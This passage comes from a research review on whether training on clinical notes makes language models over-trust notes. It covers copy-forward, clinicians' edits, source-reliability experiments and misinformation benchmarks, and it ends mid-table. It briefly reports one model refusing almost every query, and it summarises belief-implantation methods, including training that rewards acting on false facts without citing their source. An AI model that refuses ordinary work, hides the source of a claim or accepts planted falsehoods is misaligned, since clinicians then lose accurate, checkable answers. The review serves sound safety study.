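The loss is lowest, at zero, when *q* = 1. A model that assigns 0.9, the right level of confidence about the patient, has a loss of −ln 0.9 = 0.105 nats per item (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural).

Now suppose the label comes from an independent and reliable check, such as a blood test. The label agrees with the note 90% of the time, and the average loss is

−*a* ln *q* − (1 − *a*) ln(1 − *q*)

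Setting the derivative to zero gives *a*/*q* = (1 − *a*)/(1 − *q*), so the best choice is *q* = *a*. The table shows the effect of increasing confidence in the note under each kind of label.

| Probability given to the note's version | Loss with copied labels | Loss with independent labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.223 | 0.362 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.470 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.692 |

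The reliability *a* doesn't appear in the first formula, so copied labels carry no information about how often notes are right. If notes were right only 60% of the time, the copied labels would look the same and would still push the model towards certainty. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) similarly explains that, for noisy labels more generally, one unreliable label per item isn't enough to recover the error rate without further assumptions, and cites an earlier result that at least three informative labels are needed.

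However, a model trained to answer "What diagnosis does this note give?" should learn to answer with certainty. The harm would come if it carried that certainty over to "What does this patient have?", and we can't tell from the calculation whether a model does that. The calculation also applies only when the label restates something in the note that the model is reading. It doesn't apply to a clinician's hospital course, which is written partly from other knowledge.

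Some hospital models learn from events outside the note. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Lang1 to predict whether patients would return within 30 days, die in hospital or stay for a long time. They report that the fine-tuned models were well calibrated, meaning their predicted probabilities matched how often the events happened. The second formula predicts this. But a readmission doesn't reveal whether the diabetes entry was true, so this training teaches the model how well notes predict outcomes and only indirectly how accurate they are. The labels for another of Lang1's tasks, predicting a chronic illness score, come from billing codes.

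The answers in *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* also concern later events, but they come from the notes in MIMIC-III. If a later note copied an error from an earlier one, an answer taken from it could make the error look correct.

### Corrections in the record, and copies that hide them

Raw notes contain more information than a single copied label because later entries sometimes correct earlier ones. A model that assigned probability 1 to diabetes appearing in the next note would incur a large loss if the clinician had dropped the diagnosis after a normal blood test. This is a good reason to doubt that continued pretraining on notes necessarily teaches blind trust.

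The model can use a correction in this way only if it sees the error and the correction together. The one-billion-parameter version of Lang1 had a context window of 2,048 tokens. Its notes averaged about 440 tokens, so even if the developers had put each patient's notes in order, a window would have held only four or five of them. This is less of a problem for models with longer windows.

Copy-forward is harder to get around. Suppose a later note copies an earlier statement with probability *c* and otherwise reports a fresh, accurate check. The later note then agrees with the earlier one with probability

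*c* + (1 − *c*)*a*

With *a* = 0.9 and no copying, the two notes agree 90% of the time, which is how often the first note is right. If half of the statements are copies, the notes agree 95% of the time, and if nine in ten are copies, they agree 99% of the time. A model that predicted such records perfectly would learn the rate of agreement between notes, which overstates their accuracy. Half is a realistic illustration, since about half of the words in one large health system's notes duplicated earlier text, although the share of copied statements may differ.

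Copying also makes an error look confirmed. For example, five notes might all report diabetes in a patient who was beforehand as likely to have it as not. If five clinicians checked independently, each with a 0.9 probability of being right, the odds that the patient has diabetes are 9⁵ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1. If one clinician checked and the other four copied the result, the odds are only 9 to 1.

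A model could in principle learn to discount repeats that have identical wording, but next-token prediction does little to encourage this, because the best way to predict copied text is to copy it. *Estimating Redundancy in Clinical Text* (2021) found that clinical text had between a third and two-thirds of the entropy of general text, so the next token was much easier to predict for a model trained on it.

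One experiment suggests that consistent errors are harder for training to filter out than random ones. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) trained small models on math problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment (86 million parameters) gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability, measured against every error the generator could have produced. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, it gave the correct solution 48.8%, so it did not favor the correct solution. Smaller models did not favor it in either case. With a different kind of false rule, the wrong solution was slightly less probable than the correct solution.

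The closest match to a consistent false rule in clinical notes is probably a template that inserts the same normal exam findings for every patient. A copied error is consistent only within one patient's record. The comparison is loose because nobody has run this experiment on notes.

Developers can remove some of the repetition. *Building Patient Journeys in Hebrew* (2025) describes continued pretraining on about five million hospital records, in which the developers tried to limit the duplicates that copy-forward creates. But thorough removal also discards some repetition that would have been informative. In *Clinical Text Deduplication Practices for Efficient Pretraining and Improved Clinical Tasks* (2023), deleting sentences repeated within and between notes cut the median MIMIC-III note from 139 words to 10.

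### What models learn from clinicians' edits

Hospitals that use AI scribes collect clinicians' edits to draft notes every day, and these edits are a new kind of training material. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model learns from them. They first examined 30,000 real encounters from Abridge, a company that sells an AI scribe and employs several of the researchers. They estimated that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one ungrounded edit, a change in clinical content that nothing in the model's input supported. The estimate is based on software that flagged 57% of the notes and a reviewer who agreed with it in 80% of the 20 encounters checked. Because the reviewer checked so few, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to just over half.

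An ungrounded edit may be true, as when a clinician adds a test result that arrived after the draft or something the patient said in the corridor. The model has no access to that information, so it can learn only that notes contain such statements.

Real edits are not public, so the researchers simulated them. They had three open models (Gemma-3-4B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) draft hospital courses from the earlier notes in MIMIC-III. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the content and style of the clinician's own summary. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of the edits and judged all of them reasonable. The researchers fine-tuned each model on its own edited drafts and compared it with the same model before fine-tuning, so the models form matched pairs.

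The fine-tuned models' summaries were more like the clinicians' and less faithful to the patient's earlier notes. The first score in the table, from 0 to 1, measures the medical terms a model's summary shares with the clinician's. The researchers had removed unsupported claims from the clinicians' summaries for this test, so a model couldn't score higher by repeating those claims. The second score, from 1 to 5, rates accuracy against the earlier notes.

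| Model | Similarity to the clinician's summary, before → after | Accuracy against earlier notes, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.229 → 0.359 | 2.32 → 2.14 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.253 → 0.380 | 3.39 → 1.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.290 → 0.363 | 2.92 → 1.95 |

Two other measures of grounding also fell in all three models. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten admissions and found the original model's version better grounded in eight.

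The same thing happened when Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned the models directly on the clinicians' own summaries, so the simulated edits can't be the whole explanation. All three measures of similarity rose in all three models, and all three measures of grounding fell.

A further experiment showed fairly clearly that the ungrounded edits were the cause. The researchers reversed a growing share of them before training Qwen, then measured how many of the summary's claims the earlier notes support. The original model scored 0.900. It scored 0.753 after training on all the edits, 0.811 with half of the ungrounded ones reversed, and 0.880 with all of them reversed. Similarity to the clinicians' summaries barely changed. Length doesn't explain the result, since the model trained on the filtered edits still wrote summaries twice as long as the original model's. Grounding recovered less fully when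 Claude Opus 4.8 did the filtering instead of GPT-5.5.

*A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024) found a similar result earlier and on a smaller scale. Two medical experts marked unsupported statements in 100 summaries that doctors had written for patients. Models fine-tuned on cleaned versions produced fewer hallucinations.

The models in these studies learned to imitate a genre, including its tendency to state things that the earlier notes don't contain. Models may also learn style more easily than substance. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on German medical web text. Ratings of the models' free-text answers reached 90% of their eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, compared with 3.5 billion for scores on medical knowledge questions. This difference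 fell just short of statistical significance, but the researchers think the early gains were mostly in style.

The size of the drop in Jeong and colleagues' study is less certain than its direction. MIMIC-III is missing many of the notes that clinicians had, so some statements count as ungrounded only because the supporting note isn't in the database. A hospital that trained on complete records would probably see a smaller effect, but those records would still leave out conversations that nobody wrote down.

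These results don't measure whether the models believe the notes, because the researchers planted no false statements in the earlier notes and didn't test whether fine-tuning made the models more likely to accept false statements. If anything, the training rewarded the models for going beyond the notes in the prompt. Grounding scores, like other measures of faithfulness, couldn't reveal excessive trust because they don't penalise models for repeating errors from the notes.

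## Can training teach a model which sources to trust?

Training on a document can affect a model in two ways. The model can absorb the document's claims and repeat them later without the document in its prompt. It can also learn to trust that kind of document, so that it accepts the claims of a new one that appears in its prompt. Absorbing a false allergy from one patient's note will make the model wrong about that patient, who may never come up again, while trusting notes in general could make it wrong about any patient whose note contains an error. The hypothesis about fine-tuning on notes concerns this general trust, but most of the relevant experiments measured absorption.

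### Statements from a reliable and an unreliable source

Two research teams tested in 2023 whether ordinary training can teach a model how reliable its sources are. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024, first version 2023), Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They replaced the names of 4,000 famous people with aliases, which were random strings such as "xyz". Some training examples were questions with answers, such as "What did xyz do? Queen". Others were definitions that linked an alias to a person, such as "xyz Cleopatra". Each definition began with a tag, another random string, which stood for its source. Because the tags had no meaning, the model could learn about them only from the training.

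The experiment had three steps:

1. In the first stage of training, the model saw definitions and, as separate examples, questions and answers about the same aliases. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers. Definitions with the unreliable tag never did. One might equate an alias with Socrates, for instance, while the answers described someone who had lived in the UK.
2. In the second stage, the model saw only definitions, for new aliases and different people. Some carried the reliable tag and some the unreliable one, and nothing else indicated which to believe.
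3. The researchers then asked about the new aliases without showing the definitions, and compared the model's accuracy for the two tags.

The model answered more accurately about aliases that had come with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the differences small but significant, and they plot the gap averaged over 20 runs without giving a figure for it. The gap was wider when they asked directly for the name behind an alias. The model had learned to predict both kinds of definition about equally well, so it hadn't ignored those with the unreliable tag, but it used them less when answering. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning because the first stage changed how the model learned in the second, although nobody had designed the training to do that.

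In another experiment, 95% of the reliable tag's definitions were right and 95% of the unreliable tag's were wrong. The model absorbed the reliable tag's wrong definitions more than the unreliable tag's right ones, even though the answers it had seen in training contradicted those wrong definitions. Clinical notes could be a similar source, accurate often enough that a model absorbs their errors too. When each tag was right half the time, the model disregarded the tags and relied on whether each definition matched the answers.

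Another result makes it less clear what the model had learned. The second stage included some definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen. On the direct question about names, the model did better with this new tag than with the reliable one, and the researchers couldn't explain why. When they merged the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag. Still, the model may have learned mainly to discount the unreliable source. If so, training on notes with no unreliable source for comparison might teach it very little about which sources to trust.

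The effect first became noticeable in models with one billion parameters and grew with size. The researchers also found it in Llama 2 7B and the larger GPT-Neo models. They cite a related result by Allen-Zhu and Li, who found that a fixed string at the start of useful documents made a model better at answering questions about them. The best-supported explanation is that, after the first stage, learning a definition with the reliable tag changed the model's parameters in a direction more similar to the one that would make the matching answers more likely. The researchers consider this only part of the explanation and stress that they used toy data.

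In one version of the experiment, the team tested trust in new documents by putting each definition in the prompt, directly before the question. After training, the model relied on definitions of new aliases with the reliable tag and disregarded those with the unreliable one. The result is unsurprising because the training had directly rewarded that behaviour. But the training setup resembles supervised fine-tuning on notes, where the prompt contains a document and the correct answer usually agrees with it.

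### Two invented news outlets

The other 2023 experiment tested which of two conflicting reports a model would remember. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) invented 60 chatbots and two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained descriptions with no outlet attached, each matching one of the two reports. The share of these descriptions that matched TechNews was that outlet's reliability, and the remaining share was BusinessNews's. For the other 20 chatbots, the training data contained only the conflicting reports. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and asked it what those 20 chatbots did.

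| Reliability of TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 100% | 98% |

The figures are averages over five rounds of fine-tuning. The effect looks much larger than the one in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, but the tests differ. Here the model had to choose between two accounts, so even a slight preference could decide the answer. The 92% also doesn't show that the model trusted TechNews too much. A reader who must give one answer does best by always following the outlet that is right 75% of the time, even though that means repeating all of its errors. The test gave the model no reward for expressing doubt.

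Berglund and colleagues tested only whether the model could recall the descriptions. When they tried to get models to act on the more reliable outlet's descriptions, the early results were inconclusive. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) proposes the same explanation for both teams' findings, that the model infers a source's reliability from its training data and uses that inference later.

### Documents that look credible, and documents that carry warnings

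A later experiment on a much larger model found that the apparent credibility of a source made almost no difference. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how deeply a model can come to believe a false claim. For each of 24 claims, such as that cakes bake best at 450°F, they had a language model write about 40,000 documents that treated the claim as true, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text.

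The fine-tuned models used most of the claims in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. They usually stuck to the claims when the researchers told them that their training had included something false, and when another model argued against the claims for several turns. Training was less effective at instilling blatantly false claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

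The team then rewrote the documents to see what the effect depended on. It made no difference whether the documents cited real institutions, invented ones or none. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause isn't clear.

Warnings did little more. One version stated at the top of every document that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false, and another also listed the false claims. Both reduced belief in the blatantly false claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. Being able to judge a document when asked evidently didn't protect the model from learning its contents. The model could recognise the warning when the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy. Even without a warning, the original model rated many of the documents as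 obviously machine-written, yet it absorbed their claims when trained on them.

Telling a model to pretend that false facts were true prevented it from believing them. The researchers trained a model on conversations in which the prompt said that the facts were false and that the model must act as if they were true. When they removed the prompt, the model no longer asserted the false facts. The same instruction was less effective in documents than in conversations.

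These results don't necessarily contradict the 2023 experiments. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, other training examples contradicted the definitions tagged as unreliable, which gave the model evidence of what the tag meant. In Slocum and colleagues' experiment, the 40,000 documents were consistent with each other, and nothing in the training rewarded the model for heeding a warning. One possible explanation for both results is that training makes a model much more sensitive to how well a source predicts other text than to how credible the source appears.

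Models also use stated reliability poorly when it appears in the prompt. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) told two models that a predictor had chosen a particular answer to a multiple-choice question, and varied only how reliable it said the predictor was. With four options, and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, a predictor that is right with probability *r* should multiply the odds of its chosen answer by

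3*r* / (1 − *r*)

At 25% reliability the factor is 1, so the prediction should have no effect. At 0% it should rule out the predictor's answer, but even then both models shifted substantially towards that answer.

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that bigger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but not at weighing the reliability of sources. The models' ratings of sources had a correlation of 0.41 with the actual ratings, but how far the models changed their answers had a correlation of only 0.03 with a source's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. The study tested responses to prompts, so it doesn't show what the models had learned about sources during training, but it gives little reason to expect larger models to correct for an unreliable source by themselves.

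A model may also repeat a false claim without fully believing it. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) trained some models to assert a false fact and others on text describing a world in which it was true. All the models then asserted it, but they differed in how strongly the true fact still outweighed the false one internally. Slocum and colleagues looked for a similar difference using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. Standard probes classified most of the implanted claims as true, but stricter probes could still distinguish many of them from real knowledge, except for the most plausible ones.

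The amount of text matters too. In Slocum and colleagues' experiment, models typically came to believe a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents about it. A false statement about one patient appears only a few times, even if clinicians copy it forward, so a model is unlikely to absorb it this way. A model is more likely to absorb a template phrase that appears in millions of notes.

### News written by a government

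State-controlled news provides some of the clearest evidence from institutional documents other than clinical notes. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. They found 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, that shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Only 12% of these documents came from a known government or news site, so most had web addresses that did not identify the text's origin. State media's share can be higher in languages with less text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

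Waight and colleagues then tested how such text affects a model. They gave Llama 2 13B additional pretraining on Chinese documents, followed by standard post-training in English, and asked it in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions. After training on 6,400 articles scripted by the government, the model gave answers more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Unscripted state media articles, matched by topic and date, had a smaller effect, as did general Chinese web text. Exposure to Chinese text on the same events is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

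This is quite strong evidence that continued pretraining, which hospital developers also use, can make a model repeat an institution's account. But the researchers didn't measure genre deference, so we can't tell whether the model would also accept a new claim more readily if it came from a state news article.

### A model trained to accept whatever a tag contains

An experiment from November 2026 comes closest to measuring trust in a kind of document. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe any fact placed in a particular tag, for use in safety tests. Each training example put a fact, usually a false one, in the tag and followed it with a document that treated it as true. The main version used about half a million documents covering 1,025 facts from 31 fields, including medicine. The loss was computed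 only on the document, so the model learned to write text consistent with whatever the tag contained.

They then gave the model false facts that it had not seen in training. Their main measure, the belief rate, is the share of answers that act on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt. On simple questions, the rate rose from 0.09 for the original Qwen3-8B to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The model can't have learned these facts in training, so it must have learned how to treat the tag's contents.

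Part of the rise came from the model no longer citing the source of the fact. Sutradhar and Roger measured acceptance and attribution separately in a smaller experiment with 40 training facts. The share of answers that accepted an unseen false fact rose from 30% to 57%, and the share that did so without citing the prompt rose from 8% to 32%. Training therefore increased acceptance and reduced attribution. The difference was clearer in a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, which acted on the facts about 90% of the time after training on 1,000 of them, but did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time. In a hospital, a model that recommends a wrong dose "according to the note" has still accepted the error, but the attribution gives a clinician something to check.

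Much of the change was specific to the tag, though training apparently also reduced doubt in general. Sutradhar and Roger used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong" while the model processed false statements. In the trained models, the count was near zero for statements inside the tag. It was higher for the same statements elsewhere in the prompt, but still lower than in the original model. This evidence is indirect because the count measures internal activity, not how often the models accepted the statements.

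The experiment also showed that a model can learn to trust a channel without absorbing the claims that appear in it. At the lowest of three learning rates (the learning rate sets how much each training step changes the parameters), the model treated false facts as true inside the tag but not when the tag was absent. At both higher rates, it treated them as true without the tag as well. A developer who tested a note-trained model only without notes could therefore miss its trust in them.

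The effect had two limits. When a user objected, the trained models gave up a false fact more readily than models that Sutradhar and Roger had trained on that one fact. Qwen3-8B's belief rate also fell from 0.77 to about 0.4 when the fact in the tag was written as a news article or policy document. After a further stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for acting on the fact and never mentioning its source, the rate was at least 0.69 in every format. But that stage trained nearly the same behavior that the researchers were measuring, so the later rates are weaker evidence of belief.

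### From tags to clinical notes

The experiments differ in whether they let the model compare sources, and in whether the claim they tested was in the prompt.

| Experiment | What the training data showed about sources | Where the tested claim appeared | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krasheninnikov and colleagues, main version | One tag right, the other wrong | Earlier training only | Absorption |
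| Krasheninnikov and colleagues, definitions in the prompt | One tag right, the other wrong | Prompt | Trust |
| Berglund and colleagues | Two outlets with set reliabilities | Earlier training only | Absorption |
| Slocum and colleagues | No competing source | Earlier training only | Absorption |
| Waight and colleagues | No test of reliability | Earlier training only | Absorption |
| Sutradhar and Roger | One tag always treated as right | Prompt | Trust |

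Training on notes gives a model little opportunity for the kind of source comparison used in the 2023 experiments. Clinical notes dominate the data, and most of their errors are unmarked. The NYU Langone developers mixed notes with web text when they trained Lang1, but a web page almost never describes the same patient as a note, so the model can rarely use one to detect errors in the other. If models learn about reliability only from such comparisons, training on notes should have only a weak effect on which sources they trust.

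Sutradhar and Roger's result suggests that a model can learn to trust a source without a comparison. Their model learned to trust the tag because the text that followed always agreed with it. Supervised fine-tuning is much the same when a developer copies the answer from the note in the prompt. Such answers push the model towards certainty that the note is right, however often notes are wrong. Continued pretraining on raw notes is less similar, because the next note sometimes contradicts the last.

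Most of the statements in Sutradhar and Roger's tag, however, were deliberately false, so the model had to learn to override what it had learned earlier. A model can reproduce most statements in clinical notes without doing this, because they are compatible with medical knowledge. Training on notes would therefore probably create a weaker tendency to accept what the notes say, at least when it is medically implausible. It might have more effect on whether the model accepts plausible errors that can be detected only by checking another part of the record.

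Copy-forward could strengthen any trust a model develops in clinical notes. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, a definition counted as reliable if it agreed with other training text, because the aliases were invented and there were no outside facts for it to match. Copied notes agree with each other even when they are wrong, so by that standard they look more reliable than they are.

*The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that developers train models on documents from many sources without saying where each came from, so models have to tell sources apart mostly by style. A clinical note is easy to recognise by its abbreviations and headings, but these look the same in accurate and inaccurate notes. *The SMeL Test* suggests training with information about each document's source. For notes, this could include the author, the date and which passages were copied. Slocum and colleagues' warnings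 had little effect on plausible claims, so labelling a passage as copied might not be enough. The label would be more likely to work if the training data also included later test results or corrections, from which the model could learn that copied passages are wrong more often.

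## Do models accept false statements more readily in clinical notes?

Researchers have tested this by planting false statements in medical text and counting how often a model accepts them, mostly using models that no hospital has fine-tuned. The largest reported difference is between discharge notes and social media posts, but that study used different false claims in each. Experiments with tighter controls suggest that models heavily discount claims attributed to patients. Attributing a claim to a medical authority, rather than giving no source, increases acceptance by much less, and sometimes not at all.

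### Discharge notes and Reddit myths

Omar, Sorin and colleagues published the best-known comparison in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. Mount Sinai, which led the study, describes three kinds of test material in its release *Can Medical AI Lie?*. The first was real discharge summaries from the MIMIC database, each with one invented recommendation added, such as drinking cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus. The second was common health myths from Reddit, and the third was 300 short clinical scenarios that physicians had written and checked.

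The models received each case once with a neutral prompt and ten times with a prompt built around a logical fallacy, according to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*. With the neutral prompt, they accepted the false statement in 46.1% of discharge notes and 8.9% of Reddit posts, according to Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements*. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports a rate of about 32% across all the material.

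Accounts of the study differ on its size. Dennstädt and a comment from *The Lancet*, reproduced in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, both give 20 models and more than 3.4 million queries. The Mount Sinai release gives nine models and more than a million prompts, with no explanation of the difference.

GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false statements, while Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, accepted about 64%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged over 45%, and those with more than 30 billion mostly stayed below 25%. As a group, the medically tuned models accepted false statements more often than the general ones, although one of them, MediPhi, scored 0% because it refused to answer almost everything.

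### What else differed between the notes and the posts

Measuring genre deference requires the same statements in both kinds of text, so the gap of 37 percentage points between notes and posts doesn't measure it. Two physicians invented recommendations for the discharge notes, whereas the Reddit set consisted of 140 real myths that physicians had picked from more than 760 posts. Dennstädt writes that the notes contained "the same or similar" false information, and Science-Based Medicine describes the same claims rephrased in a casual style, but neither description fits the study's design.

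Models can probably reject well-known myths more easily than invented ones. One of the Reddit posts recommended rectal garlic, and a model's training data is likely to contain many rebuttals of popular remedies like this, but none of a recommendation that a physician made up for an experiment. Some of the invented recommendations were also mild, such as avoiding citrus before a laboratory test or dissolving a laxative in hot water to activate it. A model might accept these in any document because it doesn't know they are wrong.

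A false statement is also easier to miss in a discharge note than in a Reddit post. The accurate recommendations around it in the note can make it look routine, while the post is mostly about the myth. This may matter less than it seems, because Science-Based Medicine reports that the prompts were all of similar length. But real records can run to many pages, and the study doesn't show how models would handle longer notes.

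The neutral prompt included an instruction to look for errors. In an example given by Science-Based Medicine, the model is asked to review a recommendation and indicate whether it contains any medically incorrect information. The 46.1% is therefore the share of errors that models missed when asked to check for them. A clinician who asks for a summary gives no such instruction, so the rate in ordinary use could well be higher.

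A model can also score well on an error-finding prompt by flagging nearly everything. Suppose a model flags 91% of false Reddit posts but also 85% of accurate ones (invented figures). It would accept 9% of the false posts, close to the reported average, but it would be flagging posts mainly because they came from Reddit and hardly at all because they were false.

When the prompt was neutral, the models accepted few of the false statements in the physicians' scenarios, even though the scenarios were written to be realistic. This is evidence against the simplest explanation for the high acceptance rate for discharge notes, that clinical language makes models more likely to accept false statements. Something else about the notes may explain the rate, such as their layout, the accurate text around the error or the particular recommendations that the physicians invented.

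The fallacy prompts allow a fairer comparison because they present the same case with different framing. Science-Based Medicine reports that acceptance rose from 32% to 35% when the prompt said that a senior clinician endorsed the recommendation. A warning of serious consequences for anyone who ignored the advice raised it to 34%. Most other fallacies lowered acceptance, and an appeal to popularity lowered it by almost 20 points. Phrases such as "many people support this" may lower acceptance because they often accompany bad arguments.

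Even this comparison is imperfect because the wording of the question changed along with the framing. Reuters quotes a prompt in which the user claims to be the senior clinician, so some of the effect could be sycophancy. Still, when the claim was held fixed, a clinician's endorsement raised acceptance by about three points, less than a tenth of the gap between notes and posts. The study never presented the same claim both as a note and as a post, so it doesn't establish the conclusion of Eyal Klang, who co-led it, that how a claim is written matters more to these models than whether it is correct.

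### False sentences added to exam questions

A benchmark from June 2026 largely rules out ignorance as an explanation by counting only questions that the model can already answer. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *MedMisBench*, collected 10,932 multiple-choice questions from five medical datasets. For every wrong option, they had Gemini 3 Flash write a false sentence in its favour. Each model then answered the question twice, once on its own and once with one of the false sentences added. The main measure was

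switch rate = questions answered correctly alone but wrongly with the false sentence ÷ questions answered correctly alone

The researchers tested 11 configurations of seven models, running four of the models at two levels of reasoning effort. Average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%, and the average switch rate was 51.5%. Switches to the option that the false sentence supported made up 45.4 of those 51.5 percentage points, so the false sentences did more than make the models' answers erratic.

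The most damaging sentences were formal and resembled rules. The average switch rate was 64.1% for invented exceptions to a treatment, such as a fake contraindication, and 60.9% for false numerical thresholds. One false threshold cited a hospital procedure that required inhaled nitric oxide whenever a measure of the patient's oxygenation was below 60. The rate was only 20.9% for irrelevant clinical details, which suggested a wrong diagnosis without stating a rule.

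Zhou and colleagues also varied the apparent source of the sentences, which was either absent, the patient, or an authority such as a guideline, a hospital protocol, a senior physician or a discharge note. The average switch rates were 65.2% with no source, 18.5% for patients and 69.5% for authorities. The table gives the figures for the six general-purpose models, using the higher reasoning level for those with two.

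| Model | No source | Patient | Authority | Authority minus no source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.6% | 13.9% | 94.1% | +9.5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.7% | 14.0% | 78.8% | +11.1 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.1% | 6.0% | 47.1% | −8.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.2% | 12.1% | 49.6% | −8.6 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 74.1% | 43.3% | 77.3% | +3.2 points |
| Gemma 4 26B | 73.1% | 23.2% | 80.6% | +7.5 points |

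The last column is this benchmark's closest measure of genre deference, and its sign depends on the model. Attributing a statement to an authority made Gemini more likely to switch than giving no source did, but it made GPT-5.4 and Claude less likely to switch. All six models discounted statements attributed to patients. The comparison with unsourced statements shows that the models accept confident medical statements in general and make an exception for patients. Without that comparison, the 51-point gap between authorities and patients could be mistaken for deference to medical documents.

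The authority category also covers more than clinical notes. It includes discharge notes, but most of the published examples cite guidelines or protocols. A guideline is supposed to state general medical rules, whereas a progress note mostly records facts about one person, so models might treat the two differently.

Part of the patient discount comes from the kinds of false sentence attributed to patients. The benchmark's irrelevant details, which worked poorly, were mostly attributed to a named patient, while its invented exceptions more often came from authorities. Zhou and colleagues rotated the sources among 600 questions and retested three models, and the discount remained. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then switched answers on 10.8% of questions when the false sentence was attributed to a patient, 49.8% when it had no source and 46.6% when it was attributed to an authority.

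Discounting what patients say is often reasonable, because a patient's opinion about a treatment threshold is weak evidence. "The patient believes that this tumour is usually benign" can also accurately report a mistaken belief. But patients are the best source on their own symptoms, and the benchmark doesn't test claims about symptoms. If a model discounts those claims too, it might trust a note that wrongly records no nausea over the patient who felt it.

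A panel of 14 clinicians, clinical students and clinical researchers reviewed 89 of the test items. They judged the added sentence clearly false in 73.0% of the items and the original answer still the best in 84.3%. Changing the answer may therefore have been defensible in roughly one item in six. For example, a doctor might be right to follow a protocol that applies only at the hospital where they work.

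The panel also judged the models' responses to the same 89 items and found that 38.2% were wrong, relied on the false sentence and could have caused serious harm. This share doesn't apply to the benchmark as a whole, because 75 of the 89 responses were wrong, a much higher proportion than the average switch rate would predict. Severity was also partly a matter of opinion, and the share drops to 20.2% when it includes only responses that both reviewers independently placed in this worst category.

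### Whether contradictions and warnings help

The models in MedMisBench had answered correctly without the false sentence, so they already had a basis for rejecting it. Zhou and colleagues gave them another by testing prompts that contained a true sentence supporting the correct option and a false sentence supporting each of the others. The average switch rate fell from 51.5% to 18.7%, and accuracy returned to 70.5%.

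The drop could mean that the models picked out the true sentence from the competing ones. It could also mean that the sentences cancelled out, because every option now had one in its favour. Both explanations are probably partly right. On the hardest of the larger question sets, accuracy rose from 48.7% with no added sentences to 56.3% with all of them, so the true sentence did help somewhat. Switch rates in this version were below 10% for GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but still 31.7% for Gemma 4 and 41.1% for Qwen3.6.

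A warning helped less than the contradicting sentences did. Zhou and colleagues warned three models that the added context might be false or misleading and told them to ignore it if it conflicted with accepted medicine. The switch rate fell from 62.3% to 48.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 39.0% to 28.5% for Claude and from 67.5% to 57.4% for Qwen. Unlike the similar instructions that Pradhan and Goley tested, this warning did little harm to accuracy on the original questions, which fell by 3.8 points for Gemini and barely changed for the others.

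More reasoning didn't reliably help either. At the higher reasoning level, GPT-5.4's switch rate fell from 39.6% to 36.1%, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rose from 37.5% to 54.0%, even though it answered more of the original questions correctly. Web search had a much larger effect, cutting Gemini 3.1 Pro's switch rate from 81.5% to 16.1%. The size of that improvement is uncertain, because the test used only 93 very hard questions and the model had initially answered fewer than a third of them correctly. Search also can't settle facts about an individual patient, such as whether she has an allergy.

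### Bare assertions and invented evidence

A false sentence can change a model's answer without any supporting argument. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) compared two kinds of sentence added to 8,627 of the MedMisBench questions. One was the benchmark's own invented medical evidence for a wrong option. The other only named the same option, as in "The correct answer is D." The table gives the share of all questions on which each model chose the wrong option named in the added sentence.

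| Model | No added sentence | Invented evidence | Bare assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
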